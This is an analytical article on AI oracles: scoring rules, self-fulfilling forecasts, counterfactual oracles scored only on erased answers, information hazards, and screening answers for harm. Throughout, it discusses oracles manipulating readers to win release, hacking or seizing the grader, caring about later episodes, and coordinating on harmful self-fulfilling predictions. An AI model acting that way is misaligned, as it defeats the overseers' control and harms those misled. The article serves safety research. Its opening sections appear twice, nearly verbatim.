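# Consequence-blind oracles and the screening of their answers for hazard

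## Two dangers in an oracle's answers

In the literature on AI safety, an oracle is an artificial intelligence whose only action is to answer questions. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, described people repeatedly reinventing the idea of having a superintelligence answer human questions and leaving the acting to humans. The idea appeals because people can decide whether to act on an oracle's answer, whereas a system that runs a factory or trades shares can do damage with every action it takes. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined oracles as one way of controlling a machine more intelligent than its makers, and found that even this narrow design raises considerable difficulties.

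Two things can still go wrong. Suppose someone asks an oracle, "If I do X, Y and Z, will I produce a deadly toxin?", where X, Y and Z are steps in a laboratory procedure. The question is adapted from *The Case for Scientist AI*, an essay by LawZero, the research organisation behind the Scientist AI design. The oracle might give a false or slanted answer because that answer leads to something its training has favoured, such as more trust from the user. Or it might have no interest in what happens, work out the chemistry correctly and report the result. This second oracle would be more useful to a poisoner, because its answer shows whether the recipe works.

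### Answers picked for what they bring about

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume that the oracle is perfectly boxed, so it can affect the world only through its answers. They model it as an agent that maximises a reward, and assume that at least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead to its release, which carries the highest reward of all. Under these assumptions, a sufficiently intelligent oracle produces such an output whatever the question was. The routes to release they consider include feigned benevolence, bribery, blackmail, and answers that look innocent but push events in a direction useful to the oracle.

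These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that nobody knows how easily an answer can manipulate its readers, but they reason that a design that is safe in the hardest case will be safe in easier ones. Weak versions of the problem already exist. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention news aggregators that keep their users by showing them what they already think. LawZero makes a similar point about AI assistants, which developers train to please users, with flattery as a side effect.

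Yudkowsky disagreed with the usual proposal that an oracle needs no goals, and so would have no reason to manipulate people. He thought that to pick a good answer out of all the possible ones, a system has to gather information and find efficient ways of solving problems. Whatever drives that search has to be very powerful, though one can quibble over whether to call it a goal. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the technical paper on Scientist AI, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a powerful search need not be manipulative, because a system can forecast what agents will do and what actions will lead to without selecting its forecasts to influence outcomes. The disagreement is about whether training can reward accuracy without also rewarding influence.

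In LawZero's usage, a system cares about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences in some way influence what it outputs. A system can care in this sense without having feelings or even a plan. An oracle is consequence-blind when its builders have removed that influence, so that the effects of an answer play no part in determining which answer it gives.

### Scoring rules, and forecasts that change their subject

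Cutting the influence is difficult because an oracle can acquire an interest in outcomes even when its designers reward only accuracy. The standard way to reward accuracy is with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting its actual estimate.

Let F be 1 if the procedure yields the toxin and 0 if it does not, and let o be the probability that the oracle reports. The quadratic score is −(F − o)², so a perfect forecast gets zero and everything else gets less. As an illustration, suppose the oracle's own estimate is 0.7. If it reports 0.7, it scores −0.09 when the toxin appears and −0.49 when it does not, which averages out at −0.21. If it exaggerates and reports 0.9, the average is −0.25, and hedging at 0.5 also gives −0.25. In general, an oracle with estimate p expects

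−p(1 − p) − (o − p)²,

and the second term vanishes only when o equals p. Not every reasonable-looking formula behaves this way. Replace the squared error with the plain distance between F and o, and the honest report of 0.7 earns −0.42 on average while a report of 1 earns −0.30. That rule pays the oracle to claim a certainty it does not have.

Armstrong and O'Rourke construct proper scoring rules from any strictly convex, differentiable function g by scoring the answer o as g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). Choosing g(o) = o² gives the quadratic score plus F², which does not affect the best report as long as the oracle has no influence over F. The formula above implicitly relies on the same condition, since it treats p as a fixed number. If p changes with o, the argument for honest reporting no longer holds as it stands.

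A performative prediction is one that changes the thing it predicts. A forecast may change share prices, elections and bank runs, but it won't change the reaction in the toxin question. Armstrong and O'Rourke built a toy market in which a company's profit, once the forecast is public, is 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 without a forecast, publishing a forecast of 6 raises its profit to 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. The forecast that comes true is 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). More generally, according to Bengio and colleagues, a released prediction is consistent if the system would still make it after taking into account the effect of releasing it. They add that some questions have several consistent predictions and others have none.

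When several forecasts would each be accurate if published, accuracy alone does not determine which one the oracle should give, and the scoring rule may favour a harmful one. In an invented example, a bank will fail with probability 0.3 if the oracle publishes 0.3. If the oracle publishes 0.99, depositors read the forecast and rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability 0.99. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the expected quadratic score is −0.21 for the first and about −0.01 for the second, because near-certain events are easier to score well on. Between these two, an oracle that maximises its score on published forecasts will publish the one that ruins the bank, without lying or having any aim beyond a good score. LawZero gives a more everyday example, in which a footballer playing for Brazil at the World Cup predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws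 the game.

### True answers in the wrong hands

Suppose someone has solved all of these problems and asks the resulting oracle the toxin question. The oracle has no incentive to favor any particular answer, and its forecast cannot change the chemistry. It reports a well-calibrated probability, which can itself be dangerous.

The term "information hazard" comes from Bostrom (2011), *Information Hazards*, which defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom sets false information aside because many of the ways it does damage are obvious. He also excludes harm that comes from the act of saying something rather than from the information conveyed, such as when a dictator orders an invasion.

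The toxin answer can count as a hazard even though it contains little detail. The person asking supplied X, Y and Z, and the oracle adds only one number, with no reagents or temperatures. This is unlike Bostrom's examples of a *data hazard*, the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, but two of his other categories fit better. An *idea hazard* needs no detailed specification, because sometimes merely showing that a thing is possible makes it more likely that someone will try to copy it. An *attention hazard* can arise even from ideas that are already public, when someone singles out the potent ones. Bostrom's reason is that an adversary has countless ways of doing harm to choose from, so any pointer shortens an enormous search.

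An oracle that rates recipes is such a pointer. Suppose someone has 200 candidate procedures, most of them useless, but can try only one. They put all 200 to the oracle and try the one it gives the highest probability of working. This works better the more accurate the oracle is, so every improvement that makes its advice more trustworthy also makes it more useful to the poisoner.

The same number can also prevent a poisoning, if the person asking is a chemist who is afraid of making the toxin by accident. Bostrom uses the term *enemy hazard* for information that makes an enemy stronger and so increases the threat he poses. Whether information fits that definition depends on who receives it, and I think the same is true of the hazard in most of the cases that matter here.

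## Two dangers in an oracle's answers

In the literature on AI safety, an oracle is an artificial intelligence whose only action is to answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined oracles as one way of controlling a machine more intelligent than its makers, and found that even this narrow design raises considerable difficulties. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, had already described people repeatedly reinventing the proposal that a superintelligence should answer questions and leave the acting to humans. The idea appeals because people stand between an oracle's answer and whatever happens next, whereas a system that runs a factory or trades shares can do damage with every move it makes.

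An oracle's answers can be dangerous in two ways. Suppose someone asks, "If I do X, Y and Z, will I produce a deadly toxin?", where X, Y and Z are steps in a laboratory procedure. The question is adapted from *The Case for Scientist AI*, an essay by LawZero, the research organisation behind the Scientist AI design. The oracle might give a false or slanted answer because that answer leads to something its training has favoured, such as more trust from the user. Or it might work out the chemistry correctly and report the result without regard to the consequences. The user then knows whether the recipe works, which makes this second oracle much more useful to a poisoner.

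### Answers picked for what they bring about

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume that the oracle is perfectly boxed, so it can affect the world only through its answers. They model it as an agent that maximises a reward, and assume that at least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead to its release and that release carries the highest reward. An intelligent oracle would therefore produce that output whatever the question was. The possible routes to release include feigned benevolence, bribery, blackmail, and answers that look innocent but push events in a direction useful to the oracle.

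These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that nobody knows how easily an answer can manipulate its readers, but reason that solving the hardest case gives some assurance about the easier ones. Weak versions of the problem already exist, and they mention news aggregators that steer users with stories confirming what those users already think. LawZero similarly points out that when developers train AI assistants to please, sycophancy is a by-product.

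Yudkowsky rejected a common claim among people who propose oracles, that a machine that only answers questions would need no goals and so would have no reason to manipulate anyone. He argued that to pick a good answer out of all the possible ones, a system has to gather information and find efficient ways of solving problems, and that whatever drives this search must be very powerful, whether or not we call it a goal. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the technical paper on Scientist AI, that a powerful predictor need not be manipulative, because it can forecast what agents will do and what actions will lead to without selecting its forecasts to influence outcomes. The disagreement is largely about whether training can reward accuracy without also rewarding influence.

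In LawZero's usage, a system cares about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences in some way influence what it outputs. It doesn't need feelings, or even a plan, to care in this sense. An oracle is consequence-blind when its builders have kept the effects of an answer from influencing which answer it gives.

### Scoring rules, and forecasts that change their subject

Cutting the influence is hard because an oracle can develop an interest in outcomes even when its designers reward only accuracy. The standard way to reward accuracy is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting its actual estimate.

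Let F be 1 if the procedure yields the toxin and 0 if it does not, and let o be the probability that the oracle reports. The quadratic score is −(F − o)², so a perfect forecast gets zero and everything else gets less. As an illustration, suppose the oracle's own estimate is 0.7. If it reports 0.7, it scores −0.09 when the toxin appears and −0.49 when it does not, which averages out at −0.21. If it exaggerates and reports 0.9, the average is −0.25, and hedging at 0.5 also gives −0.25. In general, an oracle with estimate p expects

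−p(1 − p) − (o − p)²,

and the second term vanishes only when o equals p. Not every reasonable-looking formula behaves this way. Replace the squared error with the plain distance between F and o, and the honest report of 0.7 earns −0.42 on average while a report of 1 earns −0.30. That rule pays the oracle to claim a certainty it does not have.

Armstrong and O'Rourke construct proper rules from any strictly convex, differentiable function g by scoring the answer as g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). Choosing g(o) = o² gives the quadratic score plus F², which does not affect the best report as long as the oracle cannot influence F. The formula above relies on the same condition, since it treats p as a fixed number. If p changes with o, the argument for honest reporting no longer holds as stated.

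A performative prediction is one that changes the thing it predicts. A forecast won't change the reaction in the toxin question, but it may affect share prices and bank runs. Armstrong and O'Rourke built a toy market in which a company's profit, once the forecast is public, is 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 without a forecast, publishing a forecast of 6 makes its profit 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. The forecast that comes true is 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). More generally, Bengio and colleagues call a released prediction consistent if the system would still make it after taking into account the effect of releasing it. They add that some questions have several consistent predictions and others have none.

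When several forecasts would each be accurate if published, accuracy alone does not determine which one the oracle should give, and the scoring rule may favour a harmful one. In a hypothetical case, a bank will fail with probability 0.3 if the oracle publishes 0.3. If the oracle publishes 0.99, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.99. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the expected quadratic score is −0.21 for the forecast of 0.3 and about −0.01 for the forecast of 0.99, because expected scores are higher when the outcome is nearly certain. An oracle that maximises its score on published forecasts will therefore choose the one that makes the bank almost certain to fail, without lying or having any aim beyond a good score. LawZero gives a more everyday version, in which a footballer playing for Brazil at the World Cup predicts that Brazil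 will lose and then throws the game.

### True answers in the wrong hands

Suppose someone has solved all of these problems and asks the resulting oracle the toxin question. The oracle gains nothing by giving any particular answer, and its forecast cannot change the chemistry. The danger now lies in the well-calibrated probability it reports.

The term "information hazard" comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom sets aside false information because many of the ways it does damage are obvious. He also excludes harm that an utterance does as an act rather than by informing people, such as the harm from a dictator's order to invade a country.

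The toxin answer can be hazardous even though the person asking supplied X, Y and Z and the oracle adds only one number, with no reagents or temperatures. It looks nothing like Bostrom's examples of a *data hazard*, the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, but two of his other categories fit better. An *idea hazard* needs no detailed specification, because sometimes just demonstrating that a thing is possible makes it more likely that somebody will manage to copy it. An *attention hazard* can arise when someone singles out the potent ideas among those already public. Bostrom's reason is that an adversary must search through countless ways of doing harm, and a good pointer shortens that search.

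An oracle that rates recipes can point to the one most likely to work. Suppose a would-be poisoner has 200 candidate procedures, most of them useless, and can try only one. They can put all 200 to the oracle and try the one it gives the highest probability of working. This works better the more accurate the oracle is, so the improvements that make it a more trustworthy adviser also make it more useful to the poisoner.

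The same number can prevent a poisoning, because a chemist who asks for fear of making the toxin by accident is safer for knowing it. Bostrom defines *enemy hazard*, the risk that information makes an enemy stronger and so more of a threat, in terms of who receives the information. The danger of the toxin answer likewise depends on who receives it, what they are able to do, and what they would have done without it. A hazard screen, meaning any step that decides whether to release an answer by judging the harm it could do, therefore needs a forecast of what people will do with the answer. Bostrom also warns that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. Someone who got 199 plain numbers and one refusal would know which procedure to look at again.

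Bengio and colleagues' safety argument for blind oracles concerns hidden aims in the system itself and excludes deliberate misuse of an honest system. Because of the risk of misuse, however, they do not propose to release the system's raw answers. LawZero acknowledges that its training should prevent sycophancy and scheming but will not make the system morally good. The system can predict whether an action is likely to violate some moral principle, but that prediction does not constrain its behavior.

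### What "blind to consequences" can mean

Whether an oracle can help with its own screening depends on how its builders made it blind, and the word covers three different arrangements.

The system may be unable to model the effects of its answers. A hypothetical program that estimates a molecule's toxicity from its structure, for example, has no representation of readers, so it cannot choose outputs for their effect on readers or help screen those outputs for hazard. Human reviewers or another system must do all the forecasting of harm. It is also hard to keep a general-purpose oracle this ignorant. LawZero argues that efficient prediction requires general knowledge of how the world works, including how groups of people behave, and a system with that knowledge can model the effects of its own outputs as it would any other causes and effects.

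A different kind of oracle can model the effects of its answers, but its training never scores it on them. This is what Bengio and colleagues mean by a "disinterested" Predictor, the part of Scientist AI that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. They require *consequence invariance*, which means that training must never reward, penalise or select a Predictor for the downstream effects of its outputs. A hazard screen can then use the oracle itself. Ordinary code queries the oracle for the toxin probability and for the likelihood of a poisoning if that probability is released, then decides whether to release it. The screen can therefore draw on all the oracle's knowledge. But because one system supplies both the answer and the estimate of its risk, a hidden aim that survived training could corrupt both. Bengio and colleagues recognise this, but argue that a dangerous Predictor would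 have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, and that training is unlikely to produce one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle is scored only in episodes where a random event has hidden its answer from human readers and sent it to an automatic grader. Even if the oracle knows a great deal about its readers, its best-scoring answer describes a world in which nobody read that answer. A poisoner who asks the toxin question still gets accurate advice, because the reaction proceeds the same way whether or not anyone reads the answer. The screen, however, must get its forecast of harm from another source. If the oracle is asked in the same episode how many poisonings will follow its answer, its best-scoring reply is the number to expect when the answer has stayed hidden. That number leaves out the deaths that would result from someone reading the answer, which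 are the ones the screen exists to prevent.

In 2008, Yudkowsky asked anyone proposing an oracle whether it would think about the consequences of answering, and whether it would care about them as the proposer does. The system he had in mind as safe would do both. A disinterested Predictor thinks about consequences without caring about them, so it has no reason to manipulate anyone. But a screen uses predicted harm to determine which answers are released, which looks a good deal like caring. This raises the question of whether one system can be indifferent to consequences and still have its answers screened for them.

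## The counterfactual oracle, scored only when nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke start from a safe but useless design, in which the oracle answers a question and the operators switch it off before anyone reads the answer. The oracle therefore cannot receive a reward for anything people do in response, but it also receives none for being right, so it has no reason to write anything true. The counterfactual oracle keeps the early shutdown and adds a reward for accuracy.

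### One episode, step by step

Suppose the question is what a company's share price will be in three months. The operators first choose the data source that will determine the correct answer. The oracle then outputs a number, o, and a random draw decides which of two ways the episode continues.

In most episodes the operators shut the oracle down at once, with a reward of zero. Only afterwards do people read o.

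With some small probability, the draw produces an *erasure*, and nobody ever reads o. An automatic system stores o, waits the three months, records the price f and gives the oracle a reward of S(f, o), where S is a proper scoring rule, and the episode ends.

The oracle must not know the result of the draw when it answers. If it could tell that people were about to read its answer, every output would earn zero reward, and it would have no incentive to choose the truth over a lie or a threat. A machine must also be able to grade the answer without help. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the quality of the answers people read depends on how well the unread answers are graded, so someone who asks whether a medical treatment works has to arrange a real test of it whenever the answer is erased.

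### Why the best answer is E(F | E)

Let F be the quantity in question, let E on its own stand for an erasure, and let I_E be 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it does not. E followed by a bracket means an expected value. The reward for an episode is

R = I_E · S(F, o).

If erasures happen with probability ε, an oracle that outputs o can expect

E(R | o) = ε · E(S(F, o) | E, o) + (1 − ε) · 0.

The second term is zero whatever the oracle writes. In the first term ε is a constant, because the answer has no influence on the draw. And since nobody reads o after an erasure, o cannot affect F, so E(F | E, o) equals E(F | E) for every o. This restores the condition that performative predictions violate. F has a fixed distribution, and a proper scoring rule pays best for reporting its mean. The best answer is therefore

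o = E(F | E),

the expected value of F given that nobody ever reads the answer. For the quadratic score the expected reward can be written out in full:

E(R | o) = −ε · [Var(F | E) + (o − E(F | E))²].

The variance term caused the trouble in the bank example, but the oracle cannot influence it once its answer has been erased. If the bank would fail with probability 0.3 without any forecast, a report of 0.3 scores −0.21 on average in the erased episodes and a report of 0.99 scores about −0.69, because no depositor has heard either number.

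The same reasoning applies to the escape answer, an output that would persuade people to release the oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal role-playing experiments in which the person playing the oracle talked the supervisor into a release surprisingly often. If people read such a message from the counterfactual oracle, the oracle is already off and its reward is zero, however persuasive the message is. If an erasure occurs, there is nobody to persuade, and the grader marks the message as a forecast of the share price. The message can never earn more than the honest forecast, and will usually earn much less. The oracle therefore has no incentive to write the message, but anyone who read it would find it just as persuasive.

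*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) reaches the same result by drawing the design as a graph whose arrows show what affects what. In an ordinary question-answering system, arrows lead from the answer to the state of the world and from there to the reward, so the system has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world. The graph of the counterfactual oracle contains two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they do not, and only the second has an arrow to the reward. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the two kinds of episode separately. There are no arrows into the reward when people read the answer, and no arrow from the answer to the world when the grader scores it, so the system never has the incentive and the ability to influence the world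 at the same time. The diagrams assume that the agent follows causal decision theory, so it weighs only what its choice causes and ignores what its choice may be evidence for.

The operators can ask several questions in one episode and add up the scores. They can also ask which value a variable X is most likely to take, and how likely that value is. The oracle answers with a value x and a probability o, and the grader applies the rule built from a convex function g to the event that X = x. When the oracle reports o honestly, its expected score is g(o), so if g is also increasing, the oracle does best by naming the most probable value.

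The function g must be increasing because the oracle chooses x, the value whose probability it reports. Suppose one value has probability 0.6 and another has probability 0.01. With g(o) = o², honest reports on them earn 0.36 and 0.0001, so the oracle names the likely value. The plain quadratic score differs only by a term that the oracle cannot influence when the operators have fixed the question, but can influence here by choosing x. Under that score, honest reports earn −0.24 and about −0.01, so the oracle does best by naming the unlikely value and correctly giving its probability as 1%.

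### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on their toy market of 26 companies. If nobody sees a forecast, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so the first makes 25 and the last makes nothing. If people do see it, the profit is 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It took a list of 26 digits, with a single 1 marking the company, and output a predicted profit. It learned only from the erased episodes.

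The network's mean squared error went to zero in the episodes where nobody saw the forecast, but not in those where the public saw it, because the network had learned what each company would earn if the forecast went unseen. The table is calculated from the paper's formula, for a network that has learned those profits perfectly.

| Company | Profit if nobody reads the forecast (and the oracle's forecast) | Profit once people read it | Forecast that would have come true |
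|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 32.5 | 43.75 |
| 13 | 13 | 16.9 | 22.75 |
| 20 | 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every published forecast falls short of the actual profit by 30% of the forecast, and the mean squared error across the 26 companies is about 19. More training does not reduce this error. Training on published profits instead would move the forecasts towards those in the last column, each of which is 1.75 times the unread profit.

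The experiment confirms the derivation and shows how much the design reduces accuracy. It is weak evidence about manipulation, because the network only turns a company number into a profit figure. Such a network has no model of investors and its output cannot carry a message, so it could not have manipulated anyone under any scoring scheme.

### Forecasts of a world without the forecast

Heitzig (2026) objects to this drawback in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, pointing out that once someone has asked a question and read the answer, the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false, and they knew when they asked that it would be. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the counterfactual answer describes a world other than the one they are in. People consult an oracle so that its answers will influence them, and Heitzig would rather have it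 predict what will happen once they have read the answer.

Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, gives a reason to prefer forecasts of a world where nobody reads the answer. A predictor that accounts for the publication of its own forecasts has to output a number that comes true once people know it, and nobody can tell in advance where that number will lie without a very good understanding of the world. The counterfactual forecast is easy to interpret because it gives what would have happened if nobody had seen it, and its definition is not circular.

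How much the objection matters depends on the question. It doesn't matter for the toxin question, since the reaction is the same whether or not anyone reads the answer. Someone who asks about risks may well prefer a prediction of what happens if nobody reads it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), which describes a variant of the design, notes that a person asking an oracle to identify future dangers hopes that its predictions will help keep them from coming true. A forecast of the flood damage to expect if nobody acts is a good reason to build a dam, even though the dam will prevent that damage. But a depositor who wants to know whether the bank will survive tomorrow, after everyone has read the forecast, gets the wrong answer because the oracle predicts what happens if nobody reads it.

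Armstrong also shows that the design can work without rewards. His second version is a predictor that receives a series of observations and forecasts the next one. A special message enters the record whenever an erasure occurs, and the predictor always forecasts as though that message had just arrived. If no information leaks out of the box, the probability of the next observation given an erasure does not depend on the forecast, as the derivation assumed. The operators can also run the predictor without the message and compare the two forecasts. For company 20 these would be 6 and 10.5, and the gap indicates how far a published forecast could move the outcome.

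### Supervised learning on episodes picked at random

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) restates the design in ordinary machine-learning terms instead of counterfactual worlds. An erasure means that the current episode has become a training episode, in which a simple program measures the distance between the oracle's answer and a label, which is the correct answer as later determined. The oracle must have no causal influence on the label, so its answer stays isolated until the distance is computed. People may look at the question and even produce the label themselves, provided they have not seen the answer. Training continues for as long as the oracle is in use, so that the oracle can adapt when the world changes.

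In this version, the oracle's answers do not affect its training labels, which protects against self-confirming forecasts. Standard supervised learning often has the same protection. Everitt and colleagues note that a system trained on labels its answers did not affect will still behave, once in use, as if its answers had no effect on what it predicts. The protection fails when earlier answers have influenced the labels, as when a stock predictor learns from prices that its own customers have moved.

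*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, by Christiano, describes essentially the same scheme under another name and explains why operators might want more than training on historical data. Collecting labelled data, training a system on it and then putting the system to use has two familiar weaknesses. The world drifts away from the data, and the data contain accidental correlations that do not hold elsewhere. Under counterfactual oversight, the operators label a random sample of the cases that the system meets in use, and they decide whether to include each case only after the system has dealt with it. If the system cannot predict which cases will be chosen, the cases it trains on cannot differ noticeably from those it meets in use, so good behaviour on the first implies good behaviour on the second. Christiano expects this to be overkill in most applications, but he values it as evidence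 that supervised learning has a robust version to fall back on if the usual weaknesses become severe in very powerful systems.

His own use for the scheme differs somewhat from forecasting share prices. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, the grader is a person whom the system consults on rare, random occasions. The rest of the time, the system does what it predicts that person would have told it to do. This helps when nobody can write down the full objective. A rule of buying any asset that will probably be worth more tomorrow can go wrong if the asset is frozen or the purchase turns out to be unethical, and a human overseer might notice. Because consultations are rare, the overseer can also think for longer about each one.

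Christiano's guarantee concerns the system's behaviour on the cases it meets, but it does not make the forecasts equally accurate in both kinds of episode. The network treated the same 26 companies identically whether or not the public saw the forecast, yet it was right in only one kind of episode.

### The grader is part of the world

Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that their designs are "both safe and useful", which Wei Dai thought wrong or misleading. One gap is that their argument depends on the automatic grader not being vulnerable to manipulation, a condition they state themselves. Dai at first believed that supervised learning met this condition, because a program that measures the distance between two numbers offers very little to manipulate.

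In the discussion of Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes that distance, and the oracle's predictions can affect physical machines. Making the grader very hard to hack is like making the box very hard to escape from, because in both cases the operators are still running a system that looks for ways to hurt them. The reply was that the operators could hold the answer in a memory buffer, process it as little as possible and compare it with an independently generated label. This should at least be much less risky than letting people see the answer before the label exists.

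The discussion then raised a harder problem, which is that training might produce either a model that minimises the real distance between its answer and the label or one that minimises the figure the grader records. The two behave identically in every training episode in which nobody hacks the grader, so the designers cannot tell them apart by their scores. Even the model that minimises the real distance could be dangerous, because it might break out of its box and change the label, for instance by pushing the share price towards its forecast. The designers need a model that minimises the real distance while acting as though it had no influence on the label, which one participant called "a rather unnatural kind of agent". Dai later added a note to the post saying that he had changed his mind about whether the precautions make reward hacking impossible.

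A hostile party might also seize the grader without any help from the oracle. In one of Dai's scenarios, the oracle predicts that an unaligned AI or an unfriendly government will gain control of its training signal, and gives the answer that this party would reward. Hiding the answer from readers doesn't prevent this, because the takeover happens even when nobody reads the answer, which is when the oracle is scored.

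### Before the oracle has learned anything

The derivation describes an oracle that already knows its best answer. A real network has to learn it, and if 1% of episodes are erased, people read 99 answers for every one that the network learns from. The early answers are close to random, and one could happen to be a message that gets the oracle released. The shutdown would not prevent this, because the message would have the same effect on its reader whether or not the oracle had anything to gain.

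The oracle is unlikely to produce a dangerous message by pure chance, because random text rarely persuades anyone and nothing in the training favours persuasive messages. The operators can reduce the risk further by training first on past questions with known outcomes and using erasures only to keep the oracle up to date. They can also restrict it to a short list of safe answers, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle.

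Faults with a systematic cause are more troubling. Suppose one unusual type of question reliably gets a dangerous and inaccurate answer. At the same erasure rate, people will on average read 99 of these answers before the grader scores one and training begins to correct the fault. Christiano's guarantee still holds, in that the scored cases are a fair sample of all cases, but that sample can be too small to catch a rare disaster in time.

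Giving the oracle zero for a read episode also differs in practice from leaving the episode out of its training. An ideal reward maximiser would behave the same either way, but a program that updates on every episode gets 99 zeros for each real score, and under the quadratic score a perfect forecast also gets zero. For an oracle whose own estimate is 0.7, reporting 0.7 beats reporting 0.5 by 0.04 per erased episode. Averaged over all episodes, the advantage is only 0.0004, which a learner could easily miss amid the noise. Skipping the update on read episodes avoids this problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula uses the zero, but in their experiment the network received no feedback from published forecasts, so it did not update on them.

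### A model that cares about later episodes

Shutting the oracle down ends the episode, but a nearly identical oracle will probably face a similar question the next day. If training has produced a model whose objective includes the success of its successors, writing the escape message can serve that objective. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the reward episodic and assume that the oracle therefore maximises only its reward in the current episode. People discussing Dai's post called a failure of this assumption *non-myopia* and disagreed about how likely it was.

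One hypothetical learning procedure leaves a model unchanged after each episode in which it succeeds and scrambles all its parameters after each one in which it fails. Each step looks only at the current episode. But a single failure wipes the model out, so in the long run the procedure should arrive at a model that brings about success in every future episode, by whatever means.

Dai doubted that this applies to gradient descent, which trains most neural networks by adjusting their parameters to reduce the error on the current episode. A model that gives up accuracy now to get an easier question later has a larger error now, so gradient descent should push it away from that behaviour. Another participant said most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, to optimising the reward within each episode.

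This reply is good but incomplete, because the problem could return in two ways. Developers sometimes train a population of models and keep the ones that do best over many episodes, which directly rewards influence across episodes. A model may also come to care about later episodes because that is easier to learn, especially if the boundary between episodes is blurred, as it tends to be in the real world. Such a model could still score perfectly on every erased question, so developers might not be able to detect this from its score.

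### Several oracles in one world

People whose answer has been erased will be tempted to ask again, but Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid them to put the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle's best answer is E(F | E₁), the expected value given that its own answer is erased. The people asking want E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value given that both answers are erased, so that neither oracle has had any influence. If the first oracle expects them to ask again, it is scored on a world in which someone reads the second oracle's answer.

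In the toy market, suppose the company makes 6 if nobody reads a forecast, and 1% of answers are erased. If people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, which forecasts 6, and then stop, the first oracle's best forecast is 7.78, because in 99% of its scored episodes the public reads the second forecast and the profit rises to 7.8. If people instead keep asking until they get an answer, somebody always ends up reading a forecast, and the only forecast consistent across successive oracles is 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that the erasures were supposed to rule out.

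One possible repair is to score the oracle as if all later answers were erased too. But three erasures in a row would have a probability of one in a million, and the oracle would be describing an unlikely world in which users are unusually frustrated because they keep getting no answer. Not asking again is simpler, if people will keep to it.

Even that rule does not help when the oracles belong to different owners. Suppose two firms each run a counterfactual oracle on the same company and make their random draws independently. When one firm's answer is erased, the other's is nearly always public. If the two oracles always give the same forecast, that forecast settles at about 10.39. Each oracle learns from a world that the other has influenced, although neither can affect its own score. The firms could fix this by sharing one random draw, so that both answers are erased together, but they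 would have to know about each other and agree to share it.

In the bank example, where 0.3 and 0.99 would both come true, a group of such oracles might drift to either number. They might also choose the more harmful one on purpose. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) warn in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a model could reason that similarly trained models will make much the same prediction as it does, and then choose a prediction that fulfils itself when they all make it. An oracle that reasoned this way would prefer 0.99, because the other oracles' matching forecasts would ruin the bank and near-certain outcomes score better. The causal diagrams cannot represent this possibility because they assume an agent that ignores any evidence its own choice provides.

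### When the predicted text comes from another AI

If the oracle forecasts text instead of a number, such as next year's best paper on some problem, it has to predict what an author will write, and that author may be an AI. Hubinger and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, write a short essay on the future of AI, and at the end it attributed the essay to "an AI writer". They caution that the model's later training may have biased it towards describing itself as an AI. When they asked about authorship at the start of the text, it gave a human name.

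Their more general argument does not depend on that model. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly the work of exceptional human players, but by 2022 it was almost certainly a machine's. As AI systems improve, an outstanding piece of work becomes more likely to have come from one of them. If someone asks a predictor for a complete solution to a very hard problem, it may treat a deceptive AI that wrote the text to manipulate its readers as the most probable source. Even a predictor that is not superhuman could do harm by making a rough guess at what such an AI would write.

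Erasure gives no protection if a hostile AI is likely to publish a manipulative text, because that text, or something close to it, is then the correct answer. The oracle earned nothing for choosing the escape message for its effect on readers, but it earns the highest available score for reproducing the hostile AI's text in the erased episodes. It gives the same answer in the other episodes, where people read it.

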